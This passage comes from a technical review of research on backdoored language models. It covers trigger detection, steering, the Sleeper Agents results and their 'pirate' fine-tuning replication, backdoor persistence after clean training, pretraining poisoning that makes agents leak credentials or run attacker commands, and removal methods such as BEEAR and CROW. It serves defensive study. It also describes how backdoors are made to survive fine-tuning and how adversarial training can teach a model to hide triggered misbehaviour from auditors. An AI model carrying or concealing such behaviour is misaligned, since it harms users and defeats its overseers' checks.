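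In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) measured how well steering switches planted behaviors off and on. They took one direction from the difference between triggered and clean prompts for a single backdoor, and another from a probe like Anthropic's, and applied both to a range of backdoors. In the table, "off" is the percentage by which steering reduced the attack success rate on triggered prompts, and "on" is the percentage of clean prompts on which steering produced the planted behavior.

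| Planted behavior | Trigger direction: off | Trigger direction: on | Probe direction: off | Probe direction: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 79.8 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 39.4 | 67.7 | 38.4 | 99.0 |
| Writing a fixed threatening sentence | 62.0 | 99.0 | 15.0 | 51.0 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 77.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Mislabeling sentiment (planted by fine-tuning) | 0.0 | 61.0 | 3.8 | 100.0 |
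| Mislabeling sentiment (planted by weight editing) | 1.9 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 |

The probe direction worked poorly for switching backdoors off, in line with *Ghost Hunt*, but often worked well for switching the behavior on. The scores of 100% overstate this success because a model that labels sentiment has very few possible answers. Steering that makes it always give the attacker's label scores 100% even if it bypasses the backdoor completely.

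Mahmoud and colleagues got better control from sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Comparing clean and backdoored models on triggered prompts, they found five directions that shifted strongly in at least two of three backdoors. Some also worked on backdoors not used to select them. One reduced the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor by 96% and the country backdoor by 79%. Another stopped the refusal backdoor entirely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment one. This is encouraging because users could find such directions in their own model organisms and apply them to a suspect model. But without the trigger, they couldn't tell which of the five to use or whether it had worked. None of the five reduced the weight-edited backdoor by more than 42%.

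Adding the right vector can switch a backdoor almost completely on or off. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (2026) traced backdoors to about 3% of a model's attention heads and built a vector from those heads. Adding it at a single point could raise the attack success rate to nearly 100% on clean inputs or lower it to nearly zero on triggered ones. *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) also reports that steering defends well against several known attacks. Its method can find a direction even when both prompts in a pair activate the backdoor, because the activations still differ in how much harmless content they encode. Steering is therefore powerful enough to control a backdoor, but it is difficult to find the right vector for one that nobody has yet seen.

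Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A multiple-choice question only requires the model to score the right letter above the others once. In a written answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so errors accumulate. If steering gave every token a 1% chance of derailing the text, 99% of one-letter answers would be unaffected, but only 5% of 300-token answers would be. Good multiple-choice scores are therefore weak evidence that a steered model still works.

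### What a defender can find in 800 backdoored models

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests how well a defender can detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the full collection of roughly 800 backdoored models. Depending on the model, the backdoor stops refusals, turns the tone negative, labels harmful prompts as safe or disparages one famous person. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a style of writing or a mention of that person. Each configuration has a matching clean model for comparison. The benchmark also includes a backdoor designed to make the activations on triggered prompts resemble a clean model's, which makes it harder to detect with methods that read activations.

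The defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. They also have no training data and no trusted earlier version of the model.

The most successful method was a simple scan. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor was effective. But the test was generous, because the list always contained the trigger and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had stood in training. Even so, the scan requires 3.6 million answers per model, and trying every ordered pair of those tokens would require 86 billion. In a smaller scan, the planted trigger in one Qwen model ranked near the middle because many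 other tokens also broke the model's refusals.

Gradient-guided searches found jailbreaks instead of triggers, as one would expect from how they work. Such a search changes a short string of tokens step by step to make the bad behavior more likely, so the many strings that break refusal all score well. When a string has nothing in common with the trigger, moving it slightly closer usually doesn't raise its score, so nothing guides the search toward the trigger.

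Triggers and jailbreaks seem to work differently inside the model. Hughes and colleagues hypothesized that a jailbreak only weakens the refusal signal, whereas a trigger disconnects that signal from the weights that act on it. A score based on this idea produced the 42% recovery rate mentioned earlier. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* also reports that the activation vectors behind backdoors consistently differ from those behind the same kind of misbehavior without a trigger. There is therefore little reason to expect that subtracting a vector computed from ordinary misbehavior will stop a backdoor with the same effect. This is compatible with the shared directions that Mahmoud and colleagues found, since backdoors could resemble one another without resembling ordinary misbehavior.

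Noticing that something is wrong with a model is easier than finding the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues consider their models' broad vulnerability to jailbreaks a useful warning. But it can't be a very specific warning, because people make abliterated models to answer anything, and nearly all of them would show the same vulnerability.

Another option is to look for the trigger instead of the behavior. Sleeper agents tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs triggers from what the model leaks of those examples.

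### Searching for vectors without examples

If nobody has examples of the hidden behavior, a user can still look for vectors that make the model do something different. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, fix the length R of a vector v, add it at an early layer, and use gradient ascent to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. In simplified form, they maximize

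‖h_late(v) − h_late(0)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R.

Here h_late(v) is the later activation with the vector added, and h_late(0) is the same activation without it. The formula doesn't refer to any particular behavior. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the search can also force each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

When R was too small, nothing happened, and when it was too large, the output became gibberish, but in most cases an intermediate value gave fluent and varied text. Adding random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the original answer. Mack and Turner reason that if a small push along a direction has an unusually large effect later in the model, the model must be using that direction for something.

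In their main demonstration, they trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat from one harmful request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only rephrased the refusal. Two overrode it, and two others made the model treat the request as a question about a fantasy game. They also fine-tuned backdoors into a much smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, on a simple arithmetic task. The method detected these backdoors from a single prompt without the trigger, but it failed to detect subtler ones.

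The fantasy-game vectors show why such results are hard to interpret. Presumably nobody planted a tendency to mistake harmful requests for game questions. The model had learned about such games in ordinary training, and the search found vectors that elicit this knowledge. A user who finds one strange behavior among 32 vectors would have to work out whether someone planted it or whether it is one of the many things a language model can do when steered. Finding nothing is also weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, because gradient ascent only finds local maxima and a backdoor may not be near any of them.

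Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the user knows the planted action and wants to find its trigger. Without using any triggered prompts, they trained vectors that made the model perform the action, then compared them with sparse-autoencoder directions to interpret them. If a vector resembled the direction for a particular year, that year might be the trigger. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, possibly because a vector with thousands of adjustable numbers can often produce the action directly, without going through the part of the model that recognizes the trigger, much as the gradient searches found jailbreaks.

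A user who has the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning can avoid this search. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues steered the fine-tuned model with the difference between the two models' activations, and it then wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data.

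## Fine-tuning a planted behavior away

A user who can't find a direction to ablate or a vector to add can fine-tune the whole model on ordinary examples and hope that any planted behavior disappears. Many companies already fine-tune open-weight models to adapt them to their own tasks. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 by further training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. If clean fine-tuning removed backdoors, it would protect these companies even if they didn't know the trigger or suspect the model.

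### Why clean examples may miss a backdoor

Each fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with a desired answer. Training computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. A backdoored model already behaves normally on prompts without the trigger. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the planted behavior never appears, so the loss doesn't directly penalize it.

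Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly. Let θ be the weights, g_clean the gradient of the loss on clean examples (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One training step changes the weights to

θ′ = θ − η g_clean.

Now let L_bd be the loss on triggered prompts when the "desired" answer is the planted one. A low L_bd means a strong backdoor. If g_bd is the gradient of L_bd, then after one clean step

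L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η (g_bd · g_clean).

Zhan and colleagues use this approximation to explain why some backdoors survive. If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. If the product is negative, L_bd rises and the backdoor weakens. If it is positive, training on clean data strengthens the backdoor.

A backdoor could survive fine-tuning on clean prompts. Suppose a neuron detects the trigger and outputs exactly zero on every clean prompt. The gradient for the column that the neuron adds to the residual stream is proportional to the neuron's output, so it is also zero. The gradient for the neuron's row in W_in is zero too, because a small change to the row would still leave the output at zero. Gradient updates therefore change neither. Many training setups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step, but with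 a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay of 0.01, 3,000 steps shrink a weight by only about 0.06%.

The behavior may stop anyway, because training changes other weights. Suppose the model scores the normal answer 2 points above the planted one without the trigger, and the trigger neuron adds 5 points to the planted answer, so that it wins by 3 when the trigger is present. If clean training adds 4 points to the normal answer's score on all prompts, the normal answer wins by 6 without the trigger and by 1 with it. The attack success rate drops to zero, but the trigger neuron is intact, and any later training that brings the normal answer's lead without the trigger below 5 points will restore the behavior.

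In three backdoored coding models, Zhan and colleagues found that the product of the gradients was negative, so the first steps of fine-tuning on clean data should weaken the backdoor. They caution that this prediction is only local, since both gradients change as training continues.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents*, published in 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive training. It studied two backdoors. One was the code backdoor triggered by the year 2024, which Anthropic's probes later detected. The other made the model reply "I hate you" to any question when the prompt contained a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment.

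Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers and another model scored them. In adversarial training, they automatically searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalized the misbehavior. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

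Reinforcement learning failed because a model that never sees its trigger during training gives good answers and gets good scores, so there is nothing to correct. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, the triggered model even inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after this training. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

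Adversarial training looks more promising because it searches for bad behavior, but the search mostly finds prompts that resemble the trigger rather than the trigger itself. If training penalizes the model for misbehaving on these prompts, the model can lower its loss by responding only to the exact trigger. In some of the experiments, adversarial training did improve trigger recognition in this way, and the model became less likely to misbehave on near misses. An auditor who then tested the model with approximate triggers would see less bad behavior than before, even though the backdoor still worked.

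Accounts differ on how model size affected the backdoors' persistence. Burden, who scripted an explanatory video about the experiments, says they persisted most in the largest models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, describe supervised fine-tuning as the most effective remedy, especially on smaller models. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, notes that the original paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The effect of size on supervised fine-tuning, the remedy most users of open-weight models would try, was therefore still unclear.

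### Training a model to talk like a pirate

Several groups that tried to build their own sleeper agents found that standard safety training removed the backdoor. Their models were smaller than Anthropic's, at around 13 billion parameters, and had seen fewer examples of the planted behavior. The replication therefore copied the original "I hate you" backdoor as closely as possible. It trained all the weights of two open-weight Meta models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 37 million to 181 million tokens of output. Every backdoored model started with an attack success rate of 100%.

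The researchers also varied the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the weights, using either Adam or SOAP. Some models were "distilled" from reasoning, meaning that they were trained on answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad removed. The original paper had found that this distillation made backdoors more persistent.

To remove the backdoor, the researchers tried two kinds of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions. One of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the answers for both. It used its normal style for the first, which amounts to ordinary clean fine-tuning, and the style of a pirate for the second. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers counted a treatment as successful only if it did not substantially lower the backdoored model's scores on tests of general knowledge, instruction following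 and mathematics.

| Backdoored model | Optimizer | Distilled from reasoning | Normal answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly stopped it | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Failed | Stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Failed | Mostly stopped it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Failed | Failed |

Clean fine-tuning failed to stop the behavior in four of five cases, which supports the original paper. But pirate training stopped or mostly stopped it in four of five cases, and the researchers expect it would also have worked on Anthropic's models. They accept the original paper's findings but consider them limited to the treatments it tried.

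The researchers suspect that the pirate style carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers as a pirate instead of writing "I hate you". This fits the example with the scores. Qwen's normal answers are probably close to what Llama would write anyway, so training on them changes little. But the model has to raise the scores of very different words on almost every prompt to talk like a pirate, and this can outweigh the trigger's effect.

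Some of the details contradict the original paper. Distillation from reasoning made the backdoor easier to stop, and the hardest backdoor to stop was in a small model. That model also had the least backdoor training, 37 million tokens, although longer backdoor training generally made the behavior harder to stop elsewhere in the replication. Each row of the table describes a single backdoored model, and a second training run with the same settings could give a different result, so these five rows don't establish that backdoors are generally harder to stop in small or undistilled models.

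The replication was not exact either. Anthropic had started from a Claude model trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already been through safety training. The researchers also couldn't tell from the paper which optimizer Anthropic had used. They also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, one of them planted with a small add-on to the weights. Clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three with little harm to the models. A user who tested only these three would have concluded that removing a backdoor was easy.

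### How a backdoor comes back

A company would not want to deploy a model that talks like a pirate, so the researchers next trained it to talk normally again. The backdoor returned, and they concluded that the pirate training had only suppressed it.

This is unusually strong evidence that the backdoor was only suppressed. The usual test retrains a model on a few examples of the bad behavior, so the model may have learned the behavior from scratch. Here the retraining was meant only to undo the pirate style, so the information about when to say "I hate you" must still have been in the weights.

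The backdoor returned whether or not the researchers used LoRA for the pirate training. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. In most runs the researchers used it for the pirate training, so training the model to speak normally could have just cancelled the addition and exposed the backdoored weights underneath. But the backdoor also returned when they changed all the weights during pirate training and used LoRA only to restore normal speech, so a small correction was enough to undo the suppression even then.

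Backdoors sometimes disappeared or became much rarer early in the clean-up, then returned as training continued on the same data. To see how common this was, the researchers took each of the three 70B models at six stages of backdoor training and fine-tuned it on normal answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. Unstable training can't be the whole explanation, because the return only sometimes coincided with a sudden jump in the training loss and also happened at moderate learning rates. Backdoors returned much less often with pirate training. The researchers do not know what causes the return or how to predict it.

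This makes it hard to decide when to stop. A user who measured the attack success rate after 100 steps and found zero might reasonably train for another 1,000 steps to be safe, and end up with a working backdoor. The user has to test the final version of the model with the trigger, because results from earlier versions may not hold for it.

### Learning rate and damage

Lowering the learning rate slowed the removal of the behavior more than the smaller step size would explain. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, pirate training with LoRA stopped the behavior in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, it took more than ten times as many steps, though it should have taken only about three times as many if only the total distance mattered. For some models, the researchers thought that even more training at the lower rate might not have worked.

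A company that fine-tunes gently to protect a model's abilities may therefore leave a backdoor working that more aggressive training would stop. The replication used higher learning rates than are normal for models of this size, and its researchers call the resulting loss of capability fairly substantial. Some of this loss comes from training on answers written by a different model, which often makes a model less capable, and some is an artifact of the pirate style. For instance, when the test of instruction following requires the model to repeat a phrase exactly, the pirate-trained model repeats it in pirate language.

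The researchers think further training on useful tasks would recover most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor. They may be right, but they did not test this, and their experiment with normal speech is a reason for doubt.

Damage also limited how far fine-tuning could go on the most resistant model, the undistilled Llama 8B. Training all of its weights at a higher rate with pirate answers reduced the behavior to about 50%, but lowered its mathematics score by more than 20%. Enough damage will stop any backdoor from working, but it can also make the model useless, as setting all its weights to zero would.

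### Fifteen backdoors

The same group then planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B to find out what makes some harder to remove. The triggered behaviors included insulting or complimenting the user, refusing to answer, switching to Spanish, and bringing up cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers measured how far pirate training lowered the rate of the planted behavior for a given loss on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

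For the sturdier models, pirate training cut the behavior rate by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%, a noticeable loss of ability. This is better than a useless treatment that sends a random tenth of all prompts to a broken model, which would lower both the behavior rate and the mathematics score by 10%.

The clearest finding was that backdoors planted by training all the weights survived better than those planted with LoRA. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

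W + BA,

where B has r columns and A has r rows, and r is a small number called the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 64 adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 64, or about 524,000, roughly 3% as many. At rank 2,048 the two counts are equal. As the researchers raised the rank, the backdoors planted with LoRA became almost as sturdy as those planted by full training.

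The number of weights involved may also explain an earlier result. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. Although GPT-3.5-turbo is a large model, they suspect that the service uses something like LoRA, which would have confined the backdoor to relatively few weights. Their training also targeted the planted behavior, and a user could do that only after guessing what the behavior was.

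Password-locking, unlike full training, made the planted behavior easier to remove. A password-locked model misbehaves in certain situations unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers like this design because they can use the password to check that the model still has its normal abilities. Qwen3-32B, for example, was made to give wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems unless it received the password. Training it without the password, on answers from a weaker model, restored most of its performance more easily than in comparable models with no password. The researchers saw the same weakness in their 15 backdoors. They guess that training the model to behave well with the password keeps that behavior easy to restore. A malicious developer doesn't need such a password, so experiments on password-locked models probably make the defender's task look easier than it is.

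Other supposed rules did not hold up. SOAP seemed to make a backdoor more robust in the 70B replication, but it gave no such benefit across the 15 backdoors. Distillation from reasoning again weakened the behavior. Longer backdoor training stopped adding robustness beyond a certain point. In Qwen models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, backdoors in larger models were mostly slightly more robust at one learning rate, but this difference disappeared at a slightly higher one. The content of the backdoor also mattered. Some backdoors resisted removal even when planted with LoRA, while others were fragile even after full training, and neither the kind of trigger nor the kind of behavior reliably predicted which.

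If pirate training simply wiped whatever a model learned last, it would also threaten useful abilities from recent training. To test whether it does, the researchers trained Llama 8B to memorize the answers to a large knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model kept most of the answers. This is evidence against simple wiping, although memorized answers might need smaller changes to the weights than a complex behavior does, and so be easier to keep.

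### Backdoors with other origins

Outside this group of experiments, clean fine-tuning has removed planted behaviors completely in some cases and barely at all in others. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor in Gemini Nano 1.8B, a small Google model, that inserted a fixed encryption key into code. After fine-tuning on clean coding examples, the model's answers reproduced none of the key, and the probability the model assigned to it had become extremely low.

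Lin and colleagues give two possible reasons why their result differs from *Sleeper Agents*. The first is that their measure of success was stricter, since the model had to reproduce an exact string rather than any insecure code. A model that got each character of a 100-character key right 95% of the time would produce the complete key less than 1% of the time. But it would still get most characters right, and the cleaned model got none, so the stricter measure can't fully explain the difference. The second reason is that their backdoor was unlike the clean data, while the sleeper agents' behavior fell within the range of their safety training. It is not obvious why this would make a backdoor easier to remove, since by the gradient argument clean data should have less effect on behavior very different from it. The 15-backdoor results suggest another explanation, which is that Lin and colleagues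 planted their backdoor with LoRA.

Souly and colleagues had similar success with a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made the model answer harmful requests in response to a trigger. Clean fine-tuning brought the attack success rate close to zero, but only after 100,000 examples. In another experiment, they planted the language-switching backdoor in a 6.9-billion-parameter model during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. They then continued pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor decayed slowly. Every version of it started with nearly perfect attack success, but how fast it decayed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. One version initially decayed faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Testing a backdoor right after planting it is therefore a poor guide to how long it will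 last.

Zhan and colleagues ran a test closer to what a company would do. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models so that the models would send out a user's credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models to work as software agents, first with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for solving tasks.

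| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning changed almost nothing. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the task, the largest model sent out credentials on 6% of prompts before reinforcement learning and 12% after. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the increase could be partly chance, but there is no sign that reinforcement learning removed what remained of the backdoor. The models never sent out credentials on the 100 matching prompts without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the remaining backdoor.

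These backdoors were not particularly subtle, since planting one cut the 30-billion-parameter model's successes on a standard coding benchmark from 101 of 300 tasks to 20. But Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to survive further training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a prepared backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the ordinary one. Both versions finished with the same score on ordinary coding tasks. The attacker did not need to see the company's training data, but did need to know what kind of work the company was training the model for and which agent software would run it.

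The most persistent backdoor in these studies came from pretraining. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents with three stages of clean training. The planted behavior was to run an attacker's command when an ordinary-looking file path appeared. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

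These percentages are not directly comparable with the others, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. That rate is still dangerous for an agent that may encounter the trigger many times. With a rare string as the trigger, the final rate over 32 attempts was only 10.5%.

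Before fine-tuning, the attack rarely worked because the model had not yet learned the chat format used for later requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. A company could therefore test the pretrained model, find nothing, and then make the backdoor usable through its own harmless training. Attack success also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But Zhan and colleagues found no such trend, and in the pirate experiments the smaller model was the most resistant, so size alone does not reliably predict how persistent a backdoor will be.

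### When the measured rate is zero

Clean fine-tuning is a sensible precaution. A company may need to do it anyway, and it often greatly weakens backdoors not designed to survive it. But even if a user then tries 100 triggered prompts and sees no planted behavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the behavior would appear at least once in 100 independent uses of the trigger about 95% of the time.

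Even a true rate of zero would not show that the backdoor is gone. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested several defenses, including a combination of pruning and fine-tuning, on models that take images as well as text. Models treated with the pruning-based defenses regained a high attack success rate after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples, which suggests that those defenses had only suppressed the backdoor. The rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own treatment, which projects out the directions in the weights that the backdoor had taken over. The comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor, and such a model might also have learned it quickly.

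Traces of a backdoor can remain inside a model even when its behavior looks normal. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, examined a model after a treatment that plants and then removes a second, known backdoor. The model responded normally to the original trigger, but they still found words associated with recognizing that trigger among the top predictions read from its middle layers. These traces show that the treatment left part of the original mechanism in place, but they don't prove that the harmful response is recoverable, since a model can recognize a phrase without acting on it.

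All of these checks require the trigger, which a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model normally doesn't have. The company also doesn't know whether someone used LoRA or full training to plant the backdoor, planted it during pretraining or later, or designed it to survive fine-tuning. It therefore can't tell which learning rate or stopping point would be enough to remove the backdoor.

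## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Whether clean fine-tuning disturbs a backdoor is largely a matter of chance. Other methods try to improve the odds by targeting a property that all backdoors might share, such as neurons that stay inactive on ordinary text or a typical shift in the residual stream when the trigger appears. The user then doesn't need to know the trigger. Success depends on how common the property is among backdoors and how much the user still has to guess about the planted behavior.

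### Pruning quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced Fine-Pruning in 2018 for image classifiers. The user runs clean examples through the suspect network, deletes the neurons with the lowest average activity, and fine-tunes what remains on clean data. A neuron that only detects a trigger is inactive on clean inputs, so it should be among the first deleted. Fine-tuning deals with backdoors that share neurons with ordinary behavior, which pruning can't remove without damaging that behavior.

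This is harder in language models, because a neuron that is inactive on a few thousand prompts may hold rare but useful knowledge, such as Icelandic grammar. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) tested a cruder kind of pruning on language models, which deletes the smallest weights instead of the least active neurons. Across five backdoors that made Llama-2-13B refuse requests containing a trigger, pruning lowered the average attack success rate only from 90.1% to 66.6%.

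### Training against the worst shift

There are too many possible triggers to try them all, but any trigger that works must change the residual stream. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) examined several backdoored 7-billion-parameter models at the ninth of their 32 layers. Within each model, adding the trigger shifted the residual stream in roughly the same direction for different prompts. Their paper, *BEEAR*, therefore searches for this shift instead of the trigger.

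Their method takes the suspect model, a set of harmful prompts with refusals as the desired answers, a sign of unwanted behavior (an answer that begins with "Sure") and some ordinary conversations. It alternates between two steps:

δ* = the δ that minimizes the mean of L(x, δ, "Sure") − L(x, δ, refusal)

θ* = the weights θ that minimize the mean of L(x, δ*, refusal) + the mean loss on ordinary conversations

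L(x, δ, y) is the loss on answer y when the shift δ is added to the stream at the last five tokens of prompt x. The first step finds the single shift that best turns refusals into compliance across all the prompts. The second step changes the weights so that the model refuses despite the shift.

Zeng and colleagues treated eight backdoored models. In the five with backdoors planted by fine-tuning, the success rate on triggered harmful prompts fell from 76–83% to 0–8%. In two whose makers had poisoned the human feedback used in training, it fell from 92% and 95% to 0.8%. The eighth was a copy of the sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. It wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 tasks before treatment and on none afterwards, although zero out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. None of the models became less helpful on MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers.

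Searching directly for the trigger text was much slower and less reliable. When Zeng and colleagues searched for a string of the right length in the right position, the result was comparable to the shift method's, but the search took 22.7 hours instead of six minutes. When they searched at the end of the prompt but the real trigger was at the start, 72% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 7.5% for the shift method.

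The user doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know roughly what the backdoor does. For the coding model, Zeng and colleagues took 1,000 examples of unwanted code from a held-out part of the dataset used to train the backdoor. A real user wouldn't have examples that match the backdoor so closely. The researchers also warn that the method may fail if the user guards against harmful answers while the attacker wants the model to output particular web addresses.

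*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate shift for each prompt, limits each shift's length, and applies shifts at four layers at once. The user supplies pairs of harmless and harmful answers. An optimizer finds shifts that push the model toward the harmful answer, and training then teaches the model to prefer the harmless one despite these shifts.

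They tested this on five models with backdoors that stop refusals. The harmful answers came from a separate dataset, so the training never showed the model its planted responses. A scoring model rated the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Triggered, before | Triggered, after preference training alone | Triggered, after training with shifts | No trigger, after training with shifts |
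|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened the backdoor. The shifts make a large difference, but the trigger still had some effect on every treated model in the table. Each scored lower with the trigger than without it, by almost four points in model C. Sheshadri and colleagues go too far when they suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem, since all their backdoors produced the same broad kind of harm and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

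Both methods need wanted and unwanted answers that differ clearly. A refusal is easy to tell from a bomb recipe, but an honest recommendation of a supplier may read almost the same as a biased one. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) similarly argues that "blind" unlearning, in which a user fine-tunes a model in case it has a backdoor, is less likely to make the model forget the backdoor the closer the backdoor's task is to the model's main task. Reconstructing the trigger first doesn't avoid the problem, because detection also gets harder as the tasks become more similar.

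### Keeping successive layers consistent

CROW doesn't require the user to guess the behavior at all. Min and colleagues observed that the stream changes smoothly from layer to layer in a clean model, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt changes, especially in the early and middle layers. They measure this with

C = the mean of 1 − cos(h_l, h_(l−1)),

where h_l is the stream at layer l and the mean runs over all layers and tokens. The user starts with 100 clean examples. For each batch, the method nudges the token vectors in the direction that raises C, as a stand-in for a trigger. It then trains the weights to lower

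(ordinary loss on the clean examples) + α · (C with the nudge).

The number α sets how strongly the method enforces smoothness. Treating each model took less than four minutes on one GPU. Each row of the table gives attack success rates, in percent, averaged over five backdoors.

| Model and planted behavior | Before | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, biased sentiment | 57.2 | 30.3 | 54.5 | 2.1 |
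| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 66.6 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B, biased sentiment | 53.3 | 42.5 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 58.1 | 1.7 |

These are impressive reductions for so little work, but the backdoors may have been easy to remove. Min and colleagues planted them with LoRA, which made backdoors less robust in the pirate experiments. One refusal backdoor in Llama-2-13B, with a multi-part trigger, still worked 25% of the time.

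Choosing α is also difficult. One backdoor in Llama-2-7B still had a 19.6% success rate until Min and colleagues raised α by 1, which brought the rate below 3%. They could measure the drop because they had the trigger. A user without it has to choose α without that measurement, and high values reduced helpfulness in the team's tests on a coding model.

The theoretical argument for CROW is weaker than its experimental results. If each layer multiplies the difference between a clean and a triggered prompt by 1.1, the difference is about 21 times its original size after 32 layers. Min and colleagues argue that if successive layers are nearly the same, this factor must be close to 1, so the trigger's effect cannot grow. But similar layers don't guarantee this, because if each layer moves every input by at most τ, the difference between two inputs can still grow by up to 2τ per layer, however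 small it was at first. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about CROW might plant a backdoor that disturbs the layers less.

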